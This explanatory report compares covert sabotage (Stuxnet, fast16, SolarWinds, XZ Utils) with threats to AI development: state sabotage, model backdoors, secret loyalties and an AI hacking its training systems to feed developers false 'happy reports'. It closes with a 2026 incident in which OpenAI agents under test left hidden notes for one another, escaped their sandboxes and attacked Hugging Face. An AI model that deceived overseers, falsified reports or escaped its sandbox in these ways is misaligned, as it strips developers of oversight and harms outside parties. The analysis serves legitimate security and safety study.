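| Comparing readings on the control room screens with each other | Nothing unusual | Impossible in principle, since the false values were consistent |
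| Reading the main block again through an infected Step 7 | The engineers' own code | Impossible in principle, since the library removed the additions |
| Storing pressures every second and searching for repeats | A 21-second loop, if the values were precise | Nobody had a reason to look for one |
| Measuring a pressure sensor's electrical signal directly | Rising pressure during an overpressure attack | Someone had to be measuring at the time |
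| Reading the controller from an uninfected workstation | The added blocks | Nobody had a reason to distrust Step 7 |
| Analysing traffic between the display software and the controllers | Requests for data outside the engineers' program | It needed specialists, and the plant may not have used that software |

If Langner is right that the attackers falsified the displays in the cascade hall by altering the pressure controllers' calibration, the sensors' electrical signals were still correct. A technician with a voltmeter and the sensor's original conversion table could have measured the signal and converted it to the real pressure. If the attackers used some other method, the displays in the hall may have been correct, and reading them would have been enough. Either way, the true pressure was probably available a few metres from the centrifuges.

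Iran had the technology to run all of these checks, but someone had to suspect the control system in particular, and the plant had plenty of more ordinary problems that staff could blame. Langner says such unexplained failures are among the most frustrating experiences a control engineer can have. Even after Stuxnet became public, outside help was limited. A former member of Iran's national computer emergency team told Langner that in 2010 the team did no testing of its own and followed his laboratory's findings.

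Hiding the attack also took less work than detecting it would have. The attackers had to falsify only the channels the staff were likely to consult, and they had studied the plant closely enough to guess which those were. The staff did not know which channels were false, so they would have had to set up independent checks on pressures, speeds and programs in advance, and keep them running through the months when everything agreed.

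## Hidden tampering with calculations and with software as it is built

Stuxnet falsified sensor readings and program listings. Other attackers have falsified the results of calculations or inserted code into software while its developers were building it. AI developers run large calculations and build software, so these cases are closer to their work than an attack on centrifuges is. The malware fast16, which dates from 2005, altered engineering simulations. The attacks on SolarWinds in 2020 and XZ Utils in 2024 went through the build system, the computers and programs that turn source code into runnable software.

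### How fast16 altered a simulation

Engineers simulate things they cannot easily test, such as a car crash or an explosion. The simulation program calculates how a material responds over a very short time, then uses the result as the starting point for the next step. An error in one step therefore affects all later ones.

*fast16*, published in April 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research team of the US security company SentinelOne, describes malware that introduced errors of this kind on purpose. Its two main parts had build dates in July and August 2005. A carrier program installed the malware and spread it, and a driver that started with Windows intercepted files as the computer read them from disk. When someone opened one of the target programs, the driver changed some of its instructions as they were loaded into memory. Most of the changes only redirected the program, but one added a block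 of arithmetic that scaled the numbers the program was working with.

At Natanz, an engineer could have found Stuxnet's blocks by reading the controller from an uninfected workstation. A similar check would not have exposed the changes to the simulation program, because they existed only in the infected machine's memory. The program's file on disk stayed as the vendor had supplied it, so comparing it with the original on an uninfected computer would have shown no difference. An engineer could have found the two files belonging to the malware that made these changes, although it had copied their dates from genuine Windows files. But an engineer with a disappointing result from a physics calculation would not obviously think to look for a strange driver.

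### Why running the calculation again did not help

People usually check a surprising result by repeating the calculation, preferably on another computer. SentinelLABS points out that an uninfected second computer would have exposed the tampering. The malware therefore copied itself to other computers on the same network, using Windows' own administration functions and weak passwords. In Planet Money's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, a podcast episode from June 2026, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne said the second machine would also give "the right wrong answer".

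Two computers with the same altered code give the same wrong output for the same input, so comparing them could not reveal the tampering, just as checking a controller twice through an infected copy of Step 7 could not. Their agreement could even have made matters worse, because engineers who got the same bad result on three computers had good reason to trust the computers and doubt their design or each other.

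Checking results with different software is a stronger test, and Wheeler's second compiler relies on the same idea. The attackers had partly prepared for this. Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, found that the malware could alter two separate simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, in up to ten versions altogether. The malware's rules for one older version come after those for a newer one. If the attackers added rules as they needed them, the users may have gone back to the older version because the newer one was giving strange results, and the attackers then targeted the older version too. Zero Day adds that this would have required up-to-date intelligence on what the engineers were running. The order of the rules is weak evidence for this account, but it is the only published evidence of how the users may have reacted.

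Some checks would still have worked. A computer that had never joined the network would have given the right answer. A computer with a common security product installed probably would have too, because the malware checked for signs of 18 such products and did not install itself if it found any. At a site where only some machines had this protection, the same calculation could have given different results on different machines.

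A physical experiment would have provided an independent check on the calculations, but the presumed target may not have run any. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day he believes that by 2005 Iran was continuing its weapons research only in computer simulations. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026) argues that the tampering started at about the point where published measurements of the material run out, so the engineers also had little outside data to compare their results with.

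### Working out which programs it altered

SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for the patterns that the driver was looking for. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches came from three programs:

- LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes, explosions and other violent events
- PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings
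- MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water

Only LS-DYNA has been confirmed. In *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from late April, Reversemode confirmed from the code that the malware altered simulation results. Reversemode found that a copy of LS-DYNA from around 2005 fitted several of the patterns, but did not consider this solid evidence. Reversemode also noted a reference value of 19.0 in the code but did not know what it measured, and suggested that a reader might recognise it.

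Symantec's analysts, who consulted Albright's institute, established that the malware acts on LS-DYNA and AUTODYN only during simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material reaches 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Solid uranium has a density of 19, and they write that it reaches 30 only under the shock of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze a uranium core. Crash tests and bridge calculations on the same computer would have come out correctly. The code also has rules for a third program, which Symantec could not identify. Some of the patterns could occur in other simulation software, which may be why PKPM and MOHID turned up in the first search.

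These findings rule out some of the early interpretations. Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the Chinese security company published within days of the first report, treated all three suspected programs as targets and inferred a plan to undermine a country's buildings, water management and nuclear engineering. It also said that the changes were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit of a result, but Symantec found far larger changes.

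### What the engineers would have seen

In LS-DYNA, the malware reduced the calculated stress in the core, which at those densities is essentially its pressure. The reduction began at a density of 30 and grew steadily, at a rate that would have left 1 per cent of the true value at 60. For a density of 33, which Symantec tried in a test, the remaining share of the true value is

1 − 0.99 × (33 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) ≈ 0.90,

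or about 90 per cent. Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. By the same formula, the reduction passes 5 per cent at a density of about 31.5. In the unidentified third program, the malware cut the values to a tenth all at once. Some of the tampering was therefore subtle and some of it was not.

Analysts disagree about whether the results made sound designs look bad or poor designs look good. Zero Day, which interviewed Albright and two of Symantec's researchers, reports that engineers would have seen too little pressure and concluded that a sound design had failed. But a simulated material with too little pressure is also too easy to compress. In Symantec's test, the core ended up more compressed than it should have been, and Reversemode also interprets the code as making the core unrealistically soft, which would tend to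 make a poor design look good.

The same simulation could have shown both effects, with pressure too low on one graph and density too high on another. The engineers' conclusion would then have depended on which graph they relied on. Symantec's report leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or just odd numbers.

The mismatch also weakened the concealment. Symantec notes that changing a single quantity makes it inconsistent with the quantities that depend on it, and that an expert might notice. Stuxnet's recorded pressures did not have this problem. Engineers who noticed an inconsistency would still have had to suspect tampering, and a difficult simulation can give strange results for many innocent reasons. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people mostly trusted their computers in 2005.

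The malware's actual effect is unknown. In June 2026, Planet Money still listed it as an open question, along with who made the malware and what its target was. Albright thinks the malware could have been very disruptive by wasting time and damaging morale, but doubts that faulty results ever reached real equipment. These are judgements about what the malware could do, and no user of an altered simulation has described what happened.

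### The evidence for Iran and the United States

The evidence that fast16 targeted nuclear weapons research is strong because it comes from the code, which other analysts can check. The evidence that the research was Iran's is weaker but still fairly good. Albright concludes it was Iran's from the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He adds that academic publications show both simulation programs were in use in Iran at the time.

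SentinelLABS supports the link with public reporting that Iranian researchers used LS-DYNA for work relevant to nuclear weapons. But a review of such work by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) concerns "recent Iranian scientific studies", which are weak evidence of what software Iran was running two decades earlier.

There is also some evidence against an Iranian target. In 2007 US intelligence assessed that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, which would have left little to sabotage by the time somebody compiled fast16. Israeli and German intelligence agencies believed that the work had resumed in 2005. Albright agrees, but thinks the resumed work was on a much smaller scale.

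A video may provide more direct evidence. In 2018 the Israeli prime minister presented documents taken from Iran and a video of a simulated implosion. Reversemode identified the software as LS-DYNA and measured the core on the screen as it shrank. By this measurement, Iran's simulated design compressed uranium far more than it plausibly could in reality, and the pressure appeared to fall while the core was still being squeezed, as it would if fast16 had altered the simulation. If this is right, the video shows the malware's effect on a real weapons programme. But the analysis depends on measuring shapes in a video and assuming that its colours represent pressure. Its author, who is not a physicist, declines to say whether the result shows tampering or just the complicated behaviour of uranium.

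The case for American authorship is more circumstantial. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool contained a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on computers they had hacked, to help them avoid clashing with other hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This shows that the NSA knew of the driver and was not worried about it, as one would expect if the agency or an ally had written it, but it does not show which of them did.

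SentinelLABS does not name a state, saying only that some old-fashioned version markers in the code suggest programmers trained on the kind of Unix systems often found in government work. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) goes further than the technical reports, calling the malware "probably US in origin" and stating as fact that it was used against Iran. The NSA and the CIA told Planet Money they had nothing to offer on the subject, and the Israeli military did not reply.

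The dates fit a joint campaign with Stuxnet. SentinelLABS says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but it counts to 2010, when Stuxnet became public. Antiy and Zero Day object that Stuxnet was in use well before then. Someone registered Stuxnet's first servers in November 2005, less than three months after the build date of fast16's carrier, so the two projects were probably under way at the same time. Antiy also calls the timing of SentinelLABS's report American psychological warfare in the Middle East, but the timing has no bearing on what the code does, and Antiy accepts the technical findings.

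### How researchers recognised fast16

The leaked list contained a name that researchers could search for. Somebody had uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal in October 2017, and Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019, but for years he could not work out what it did. According to Planet Money, his colleague Vitaly Kamluk worked it out early in 2026, after about two weeks, and had several AI models check his conclusions. According to Zero Day, the AI played a larger part. When SentinelLABS published its report, only one of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged the file as malicious, with limited confidence.

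Nobody is known to have discovered fast16 by noticing a wrong result. Symantec found that it copied itself only to machines on the local network, so it was unlikely to turn up on an outsider's crashing computer, as Stuxnet did.

### SolarWinds: a file exchanged during the build

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers broke into the company and reached the machines that built Orion. They installed a program there that waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with an altered version, and put the original back after the compiler had processed the altered one. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, called this program SUNSPOT and described it in January 2021. SUNSPOT checked that the altered file would fit the version being built, because a failed build would have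 made the developers look more closely.

Orion's stored source code was clean, so developers who read it would have found nothing wrong. Thompson's altered compiler had a similar effect, but at SolarWinds the attackers left the compiler alone and gave it a tampered source file. Customers could check the digital signature on the finished update, but it was valid because SolarWinds signed the software after the attackers had altered it. A better check would have been to build the same source again on a separate, clean system and compare the two results. That comparison requires a build process that always produces identical files from identical source, which few companies had at the time.

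The altered updates went out from March 2020, and up to about 18,000 customers installed one. The attackers' code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then gave them access to the customer's systems. They used that access against a much smaller number of organisations, including several US government departments. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

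The security company FireEye, one of the victims, found the attack in December 2020 through a clue unrelated to Orion's code. Someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account, and the employee said it was not theirs. FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion back to the Orion update. The attackers had removed their program from the build machines long before, so an inspection of those machines in the autumn might have found no sign of it running.

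### XZ Utils: half a second too slow

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, gaining the trust of its overworked maintainer and the ability to publish releases. Two of these, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor interfered with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine.

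Anyone could inspect the project's source code online, but the backdoor was difficult to find there. Most of it was in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like samples for testing the software and were unreadable to a person. The instruction that extracted it during the build was only in the archives that Linux distributors downloaded. Comparing the archives with the repository could have revealed the instruction, but the two normally differ in various automatically generated files, so a few extra lines did not stand out.

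Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the tampering in XZ Utils by accident while measuring the database's speed on a test version of Debian Linux. He wanted little else running on the machine, and noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He also remembered some unexplained warnings from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the delay to the XZ Utils compression library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first altered release.

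The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers run. Because the software was open source, Freund could take apart every program involved without asking permission. But nobody had found the backdoor by reading the public source, and Freund found it only because he was timing something else.

### Comparison with Stuxnet

| Case | What the attackers falsified | Who was deceived | How long it lasted | How it was found |
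|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Sensor values and program listings | Operators and engineers at Natanz | At least two and a half years, to June 2010 | Computers belonging to a customer in Iran kept crashing |
| fast16 | Results of simulations | Engineers simulating nuclear weapons, probably in Iran | Unknown; almost 21 years from the first build date to the first public analysis | Its name appeared in a leaked NSA list |
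| SolarWinds | Software built from clean source code | SolarWinds' developers and customers | About nine months from the first altered update | An employee's account had an unknown second phone |
| XZ Utils | Release archives of a free program | Linux distributors and other users of the program | About five weeks | Logins were half a second slow |

The people responsible for the software did not find the hidden code by inspection in any of these cases. The table includes only attacks that got past inspection and were later discovered, so it cannot show that inspection rarely works.

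The known cases exclude attacks that nobody has discovered, so they may include too many attackers who made a mistake. Stuxnet crashed computers and the XZ Utils backdoor was slow, and either might have stayed hidden much longer without that fault. The durations in the table are also probably too short to represent hidden code in general, because the longest concealments may still be going on.

These cases also leave out attacks that failed early. If a reviewer rejects a suspicious change before release, or a routine comparison of two builds turns up a difference, the incident may never become public, and it won't become as famous as Stuxnet. So nobody can calculate from these cases how often ordinary checks catch hidden code.

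Fast16 itself nearly went undetected. Without the leaked list, researchers would have had little reason to link an obscure Windows driver to sabotage. The only copy they have found had been on VirusTotal for more than eight years before anyone publicly explained it. Symantec says it does not know whether a modern version exists.

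## How Stuxnet is used in arguments about AI development

Writers on AI sometimes cite Stuxnet to make points that don't depend on the false pressure readings it showed the control room at Natanz. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the case to show that software can take over physical equipment without anyone touching it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites it as a precedent for cyberattacks on infrastructure, but dates the attack to 2010, which was only the year it was discovered.

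Other writers worry about hidden code in AI development itself. They differ mainly on who would plant it: a rival state, a person with access to a model or its training data, or the AI. Some name Stuxnet, and others only describe something similar.

### Sabotage by a rival state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument about sabotage between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other state, and that its rivals would foresee this and try to disable the project first.

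The attack Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe begins with espionage. Once spies know how the project works, insiders or hackers covertly sabotage it, for instance by tampering with the training data or degrading the training process so that the finished AI performs poorly. If this is not enough, the attacker can turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. They cite Stuxnet as a parallel to the covert stage, as evidence that one state will secretly damage another's most important technical programme and can get away with it for a while.

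Developers could mistake sabotage of a training run for an ordinary failure, as the operators at Natanz did with cracked rotors. Training a large model often goes wrong for innocent reasons, so developers with a disappointing model would have many ordinary explanations to check before they suspected an attack.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also cite Stuxnet, but more cautiously. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could affect an AI system's behaviour, and model sabotage as an attack that makes a model less capable, reliable or efficient. In a footnote for sceptical readers, they agree that such attacks are unlikely at current levels of AI capability. States have mostly sabotaged military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne thought that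 AI was not yet essential to developing weapons, and they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build AI as capable as people. They think both could change soon, and that sabotage would then be likely. They therefore use Stuxnet mainly as evidence of motive, since it indicates what kind of technology a state will go to great lengths to sabotage.

AI models may be becoming more like the targets that states have sabotaged before. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* reported in June 2026 that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, though this falls well short of AI designing weapons.

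Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to detect most sabotage of a model fairly easily by measuring its performance. The attack most like Stuxnet or fast16 would instead introduce faults into the computers and software that do the training. They consider this kind of attack "quite plausible", especially in an arms race, but mention it only in passing and leave it out of their analysis.

In an earlier essay arguing that protecting a model's weights from theft is not enough, Banerjee refers directly to the false readings at Natanz. He acknowledges that hardly any other cases like it are known, which weakens the precedent. He could name only one, the CIA's Operation Merlin, which fed Iran flawed designs for nuclear weapons. He replies that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, because victims do not want to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it.

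Fast16 shows that sabotage can stay hidden for a long time, so few cases may be known because others remain undiscovered. But few would also be known if states rarely attempted such sabotage, and the small number of known cases does not show which explanation is right.

Banerjee adds that an attack could make a model worse in real use without lowering its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of performance. Even a visible drop can be hard to trace to its cause. Developers might also have records that would reveal tampering with the weights but never examine them, and he would not be surprised if some companies were moving too fast to check. Engineers at Natanz could similarly have read the controllers from an uninfected workstation but had no particular reason to.

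### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could also keep the peace, because a state gains little from trying to build superintelligence if it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, though it does not mention Stuxnet by name. It describes the arrangement as probably safer than an arms race, but warns that states could still build AI with dangerous aims.

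Critics of MAIM doubt that states could see enough of each other's work. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but these reveal little about progress that comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with its R1 model in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can recognise it and respond.
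- The work takes place in many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites.
- The spying could itself provoke a conflict, or turn into theft of the technology it was supposed to monitor.

Arnold, a political scientist, worries that a state might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack without cause, or miss a real bid and have no chance to respond.

Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere. The attacker also has to fear retaliation, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rivals may not believe a threat that could easily fail and could start a war. AI development also has no clear equivalent of a missile launch, because capabilities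 improve in small steps and it is hard to say which step should trigger an attack. Neither Arnold nor Wildeford and Delaney mention Stuxnet.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. To reduce the danger, they propose measures including inspections and talks about which projects would provoke sabotage. They cite projections that even fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, but do not name Stuxnet either.

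Stuxnet supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sabotage is feasible, because the attackers got into a guarded plant with no direct internet connection. But nobody has been able to measure how much it delayed Iran, which supports the critics' doubts about whether sabotage would succeed.

Stuxnet is a poor model for deterrence because a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, and Stuxnet depended on Iran not knowing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim cannot tell who was responsible, and that early attacks can signal that a rival has crossed a line. But a victim who blames faulty parts receives no signal. Covert sabotage can still slow a project down, and its exposure years later may make other states more careful.

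### Behaviour planted in a model

An attacker could gain more from an AI that works well for its owners and serves the attacker when it matters than from one that has been made worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this model subversion. There may be no separate program to find, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Nobody can read these the way an engineer reads a block of controller code.

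| Term | What the attacker wants | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model sabotage | A model that performs poorly | In general use, so performance tests may reveal it |
| Model backdoor | A particular harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure software | Only when a chosen trigger appears |
| Secret loyalty | A model that serves a particular person, company or state without its users knowing | Under narrow conditions, or whenever the model sees an opportunity |

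An outsider can publish material online, hoping developers will collect it as training data, but cannot control whether they use it or what the model learns from it. Someone inside an AI company can access the private data that shapes a model's behaviour in the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, with some overlap because a state can recruit an employee.

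They are particularly concerned about executives, who can override security controls, have a plausible excuse for unusual access and may influence any internal review. One of their precedents is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which they cite as a case of power without accountability. It is arguably a closer parallel to a model backdoor than Stuxnet is, because Volkswagen's own software recognised when a car was being tested and fully controlled its emissions only then.

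Banerjee's essay and the later report both mention Stuxnet when discussing sabotage, not backdoors or loyalties. But the malware had something like a trigger, since it did damage only at a plant laid out like Natanz. A model with a backdoor would also behave normally for testers who did not happen to supply its trigger.

The main objection is that a backdoor broad enough to do great harm would be hard to hide. Both works open with a story set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence has corrupted a popular AI coding assistant so that it writes subtly insecure software for American users. By the time the company discovers this, nine months later, the assistant has written nearly all new code. Banerjee admits in the essay that one part of the story is unrealistic, because a backdoor triggered by American code in general would be active so often that testers could well find it before release.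 A backdoor triggered only by an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only software that contained the phrase.

This trade-off is steep. Suppose, for illustration, that testers give the model 1,000 randomly selected tasks. A backdoor that responds to one task in a hundred would be active about ten times. One that responds to one task in a million would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being active at all. To catch the backdoor, the testers would also have to notice what the model did. Banerjee answers the objection by arguing that a narrow backdoor could still be useful against a few important targets. Stuxnet's makers also targeted only one plant.

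He suggests a defence that does not require testers to guess the trigger. If a developer has a tamper-proof record of the training data, it can run the finished model on all of that data and watch for misbehaviour. This should reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. It would be expensive, and the developer might need to know roughly what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

A developer can also check the weights against a cryptographic fingerprint taken at an earlier stage, which would reveal whether an attacker had since swapped the model for a corrupted copy. But a matching fingerprint, like the digital signatures on Stuxnet's drivers, does not show that the file was sound in the first place.

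### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model. The abstract bases its case on evidence from AI and does not mention Stuxnet. Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into publicly available models, and auditors who could only question the models and study their answers have missed them.

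Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a widely used model that in July 2025 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Musk is the head of xAI, which made the model. xAI said it had not intended this behaviour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Forethought, a research organisation that also works on the subject, counts a loyalty as a secret loyalty only if someone caused it on purpose. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty in this sense, but its behaviour shows what one might look like.

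The loyalties differ in how much they leave the model to decide. At one extreme, the model responds to a fixed trigger with a fixed action, much like an ordinary backdoor. At the other, it constantly looks for chances to help its principal and decides how. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for models that can scheme on an attacker's behalf without a trigger. They thought models at the time could not do this but might soon be able to.

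Kwon and colleagues think defenders have an advantage because a loyalty has to favour somebody. Auditors can list the likeliest beneficiaries and test whether the model treats them differently from comparable people or organisations. The research agenda has five parts:

- build test models with known loyalties
- measure how well existing defences detect them
- find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical
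- protect the systems that monitor models
- look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty from a finished model

Protecting the monitors addresses the problem that engineers at Natanz had with Step 7.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), presented as a rough note, considers what could happen if such a model helped to build the next one. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee, a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with its developers') or some combination of these. According to the note, the danger could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a loyal model could then tamper with its successors' training so that they shared its loyalty. Thompson's altered compiler persisted in a similar way.

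Training may be too imprecise for any of this to work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a model may not learn quite what its trainers intended. In one experiment, models trained on insecure code went on to endorse violence and say that AIs should enslave humans. A loyalty that spread into unrelated behaviour in this way would be unreliable and probably easy to notice.

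Banerjee writes that secret loyalties would be very concerning if someone can reliably train a particular disposition into a model and it is difficult to prove that the model has it. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. The objection that training is imprecise applies only to the first assumption, and it may not hold for long. AI companies are trying to gain finer control over what their models learn, and any method that works for them would also work for an insider with the same access. Failed attempts to train in a secret loyalty might also be harmful, as the experiment with insecure code suggests.

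### An AI that deceives its developers

In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman describes how an AI might take over the computers it runs on. He points out that everything developers use to control an AI is software, including the programs that adjust its weights and the tools for examining what happens inside it. An AI that hacked those computers could alter all this software. It could also plant weaknesses in advance if developers asked it to help design its successor or the systems its successor would run on.

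From then on, Shulman says, "we get happy reports", and the developers are looking at a Potemkin village, a false front. They believe their safety work is succeeding, so they keep building data centres and robots that the AI can later use. He says the AI has a reason to stay hidden because the largest data centres are few, easy to identify and vulnerable to physical attack.

The scene is much like the control room at Natanz, but Shulman does not make that comparison. He mentions Stuxnet once, more than an hour and a half into Patel's interview, when he explains why he would prefer many small models working separately to a few very intelligent ones. He says it would be harder for a small model "to create the equivalent of Stuxnet in its spare time". He uses Stuxnet as an example of difficult hacking, not of false readings.

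Patel cited a precedent for the planted weaknesses. He said that Ken Thompson had given himself access to every Unix machine, but added that he did not remember the details. The claim is exaggerated, since Thompson's lecture did not describe taking over every Unix machine.

Shulman himself raises the main objection to his scenario. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. An AI that was plotting against them would still have to do well at everything they could check, including any work they gave it on preventing AI plots. If it showed signs of plotting, training would push it away from doing so. He calls its position "astonishingly difficult". Patel suggested that Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had managed something similar by doing good research while passing on secrets. Shulman answered that the spies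 were not trying to sabotage the project, and that nobody was adjusting their brains to make them more helpful.

Shulman also proposes tests that people can judge without understanding how the AI passed them. For example, developers could train an AI to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, they know the defences failed, even if they cannot work out how. The screen gives them a largely independent source of information, provided they look at it themselves rather than rely on a report from the system that ran the test.

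These pressures exist only while the developers control the computers that do the training and testing. Once an AI had altered those computers, its test results would no longer be reliable, and its training need not make it any more trustworthy. Whether the scenario is realistic therefore depends largely on whether an AI could take control of the computers before training or testing exposed it. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, but his estimate covers many possible routes, not just hidden code.

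Others have since written about AI systems as possible attackers from inside. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI among the possible attackers because AI companies already use models to write code and many intend to automate AI research. They doubted that existing models were capable enough to attempt such an attack. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* takes examples from human insiders, such as Ana Montes, a former senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who had access to the identities of covert agents. An AI working inside a company would be more like Montes than like Stuxnet's makers, who first had to find a way into the plant.

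In *Import AI 457*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, considers an AI that deceives other developers instead of its own. He put "AI stuxnet" in the headline, but he drew his lesson from fast16, the malware that altered engineering simulations. He speculates briefly that a superintelligence might treat the spread of AI as nuclear states treat the spread of nuclear weapons, and use subtle errors to prevent rivals from coming into existence. Researchers at another company might then abandon a good idea because their results made it look bad.

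### The argument they share

None of these writers sets out one argument that covers a rival state, an insider and an AI, but much of their reasoning fits the following:

1. AI developers depend on their machines' reports to know what their systems are doing.
2. They cannot inspect everything in those systems.
3. They lack independent channels that would show when the reports are false.
4. Someone has the knowledge and the motive to exploit this.

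If all four premises are true, hidden code could mislead developers about their own systems for a long time. This would not mean that anyone has planted such code or that an attempt would succeed.

The reports in the first premise include test scores, records of training runs, and the code and data shown on developers' screens. The second premise covers software that nobody has time to read and model weights that nobody yet knows how to read in full.

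The writers disagree most about the fourth premise. A state has spies and a strategic motive, while an executive has access and perhaps a wish for power. An AI might know the company's systems very well, but whether it has a motive depends on how its training turned out. Stuxnet is direct evidence only about states. For insiders and AI systems, it shows at most what an attacker with enough knowledge and access could do.

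The third premise fits Natanz only loosely, although Natanz is supposed to be a case in which all four were true. Staff there had independent checks available, such as an uninfected workstation, but are not known to have used them. The argument works just as well if developers have independent channels but do not use them. It fails if they have a good one and check it regularly, because they could then catch false reports without reading every line of code or understanding every weight.

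## Where the comparison with AI development holds and where it fails

Between May and July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was training and testing misused one of its internal servers and then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI, the other company and outside investigators have all published accounts. Together, these accounts make it possible to compare what the models were doing with what the people in charge of them knew at the time, which has never been possible for Natanz. The incident is relevant to all four premises of the argument, especially the first, that developers depend on their machines' reports.

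### What OpenAI's staff noticed

Developers learn about their models largely from test scores, logs and transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. At OpenAI, many copies of a model work at once as agents, writing code and running commands to carry out tasks. Each agent has a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from other agents and, for many tasks, from the internet. But many sandboxes could reach the same internal server, which supplied software packages.

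OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report released with it describe how agents used this server as a message board and then to reach the internet. Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the server | No known reaction |
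| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it crashed | Security staff found the break-in, took the server offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
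| 8 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had resumed the tests the day before |
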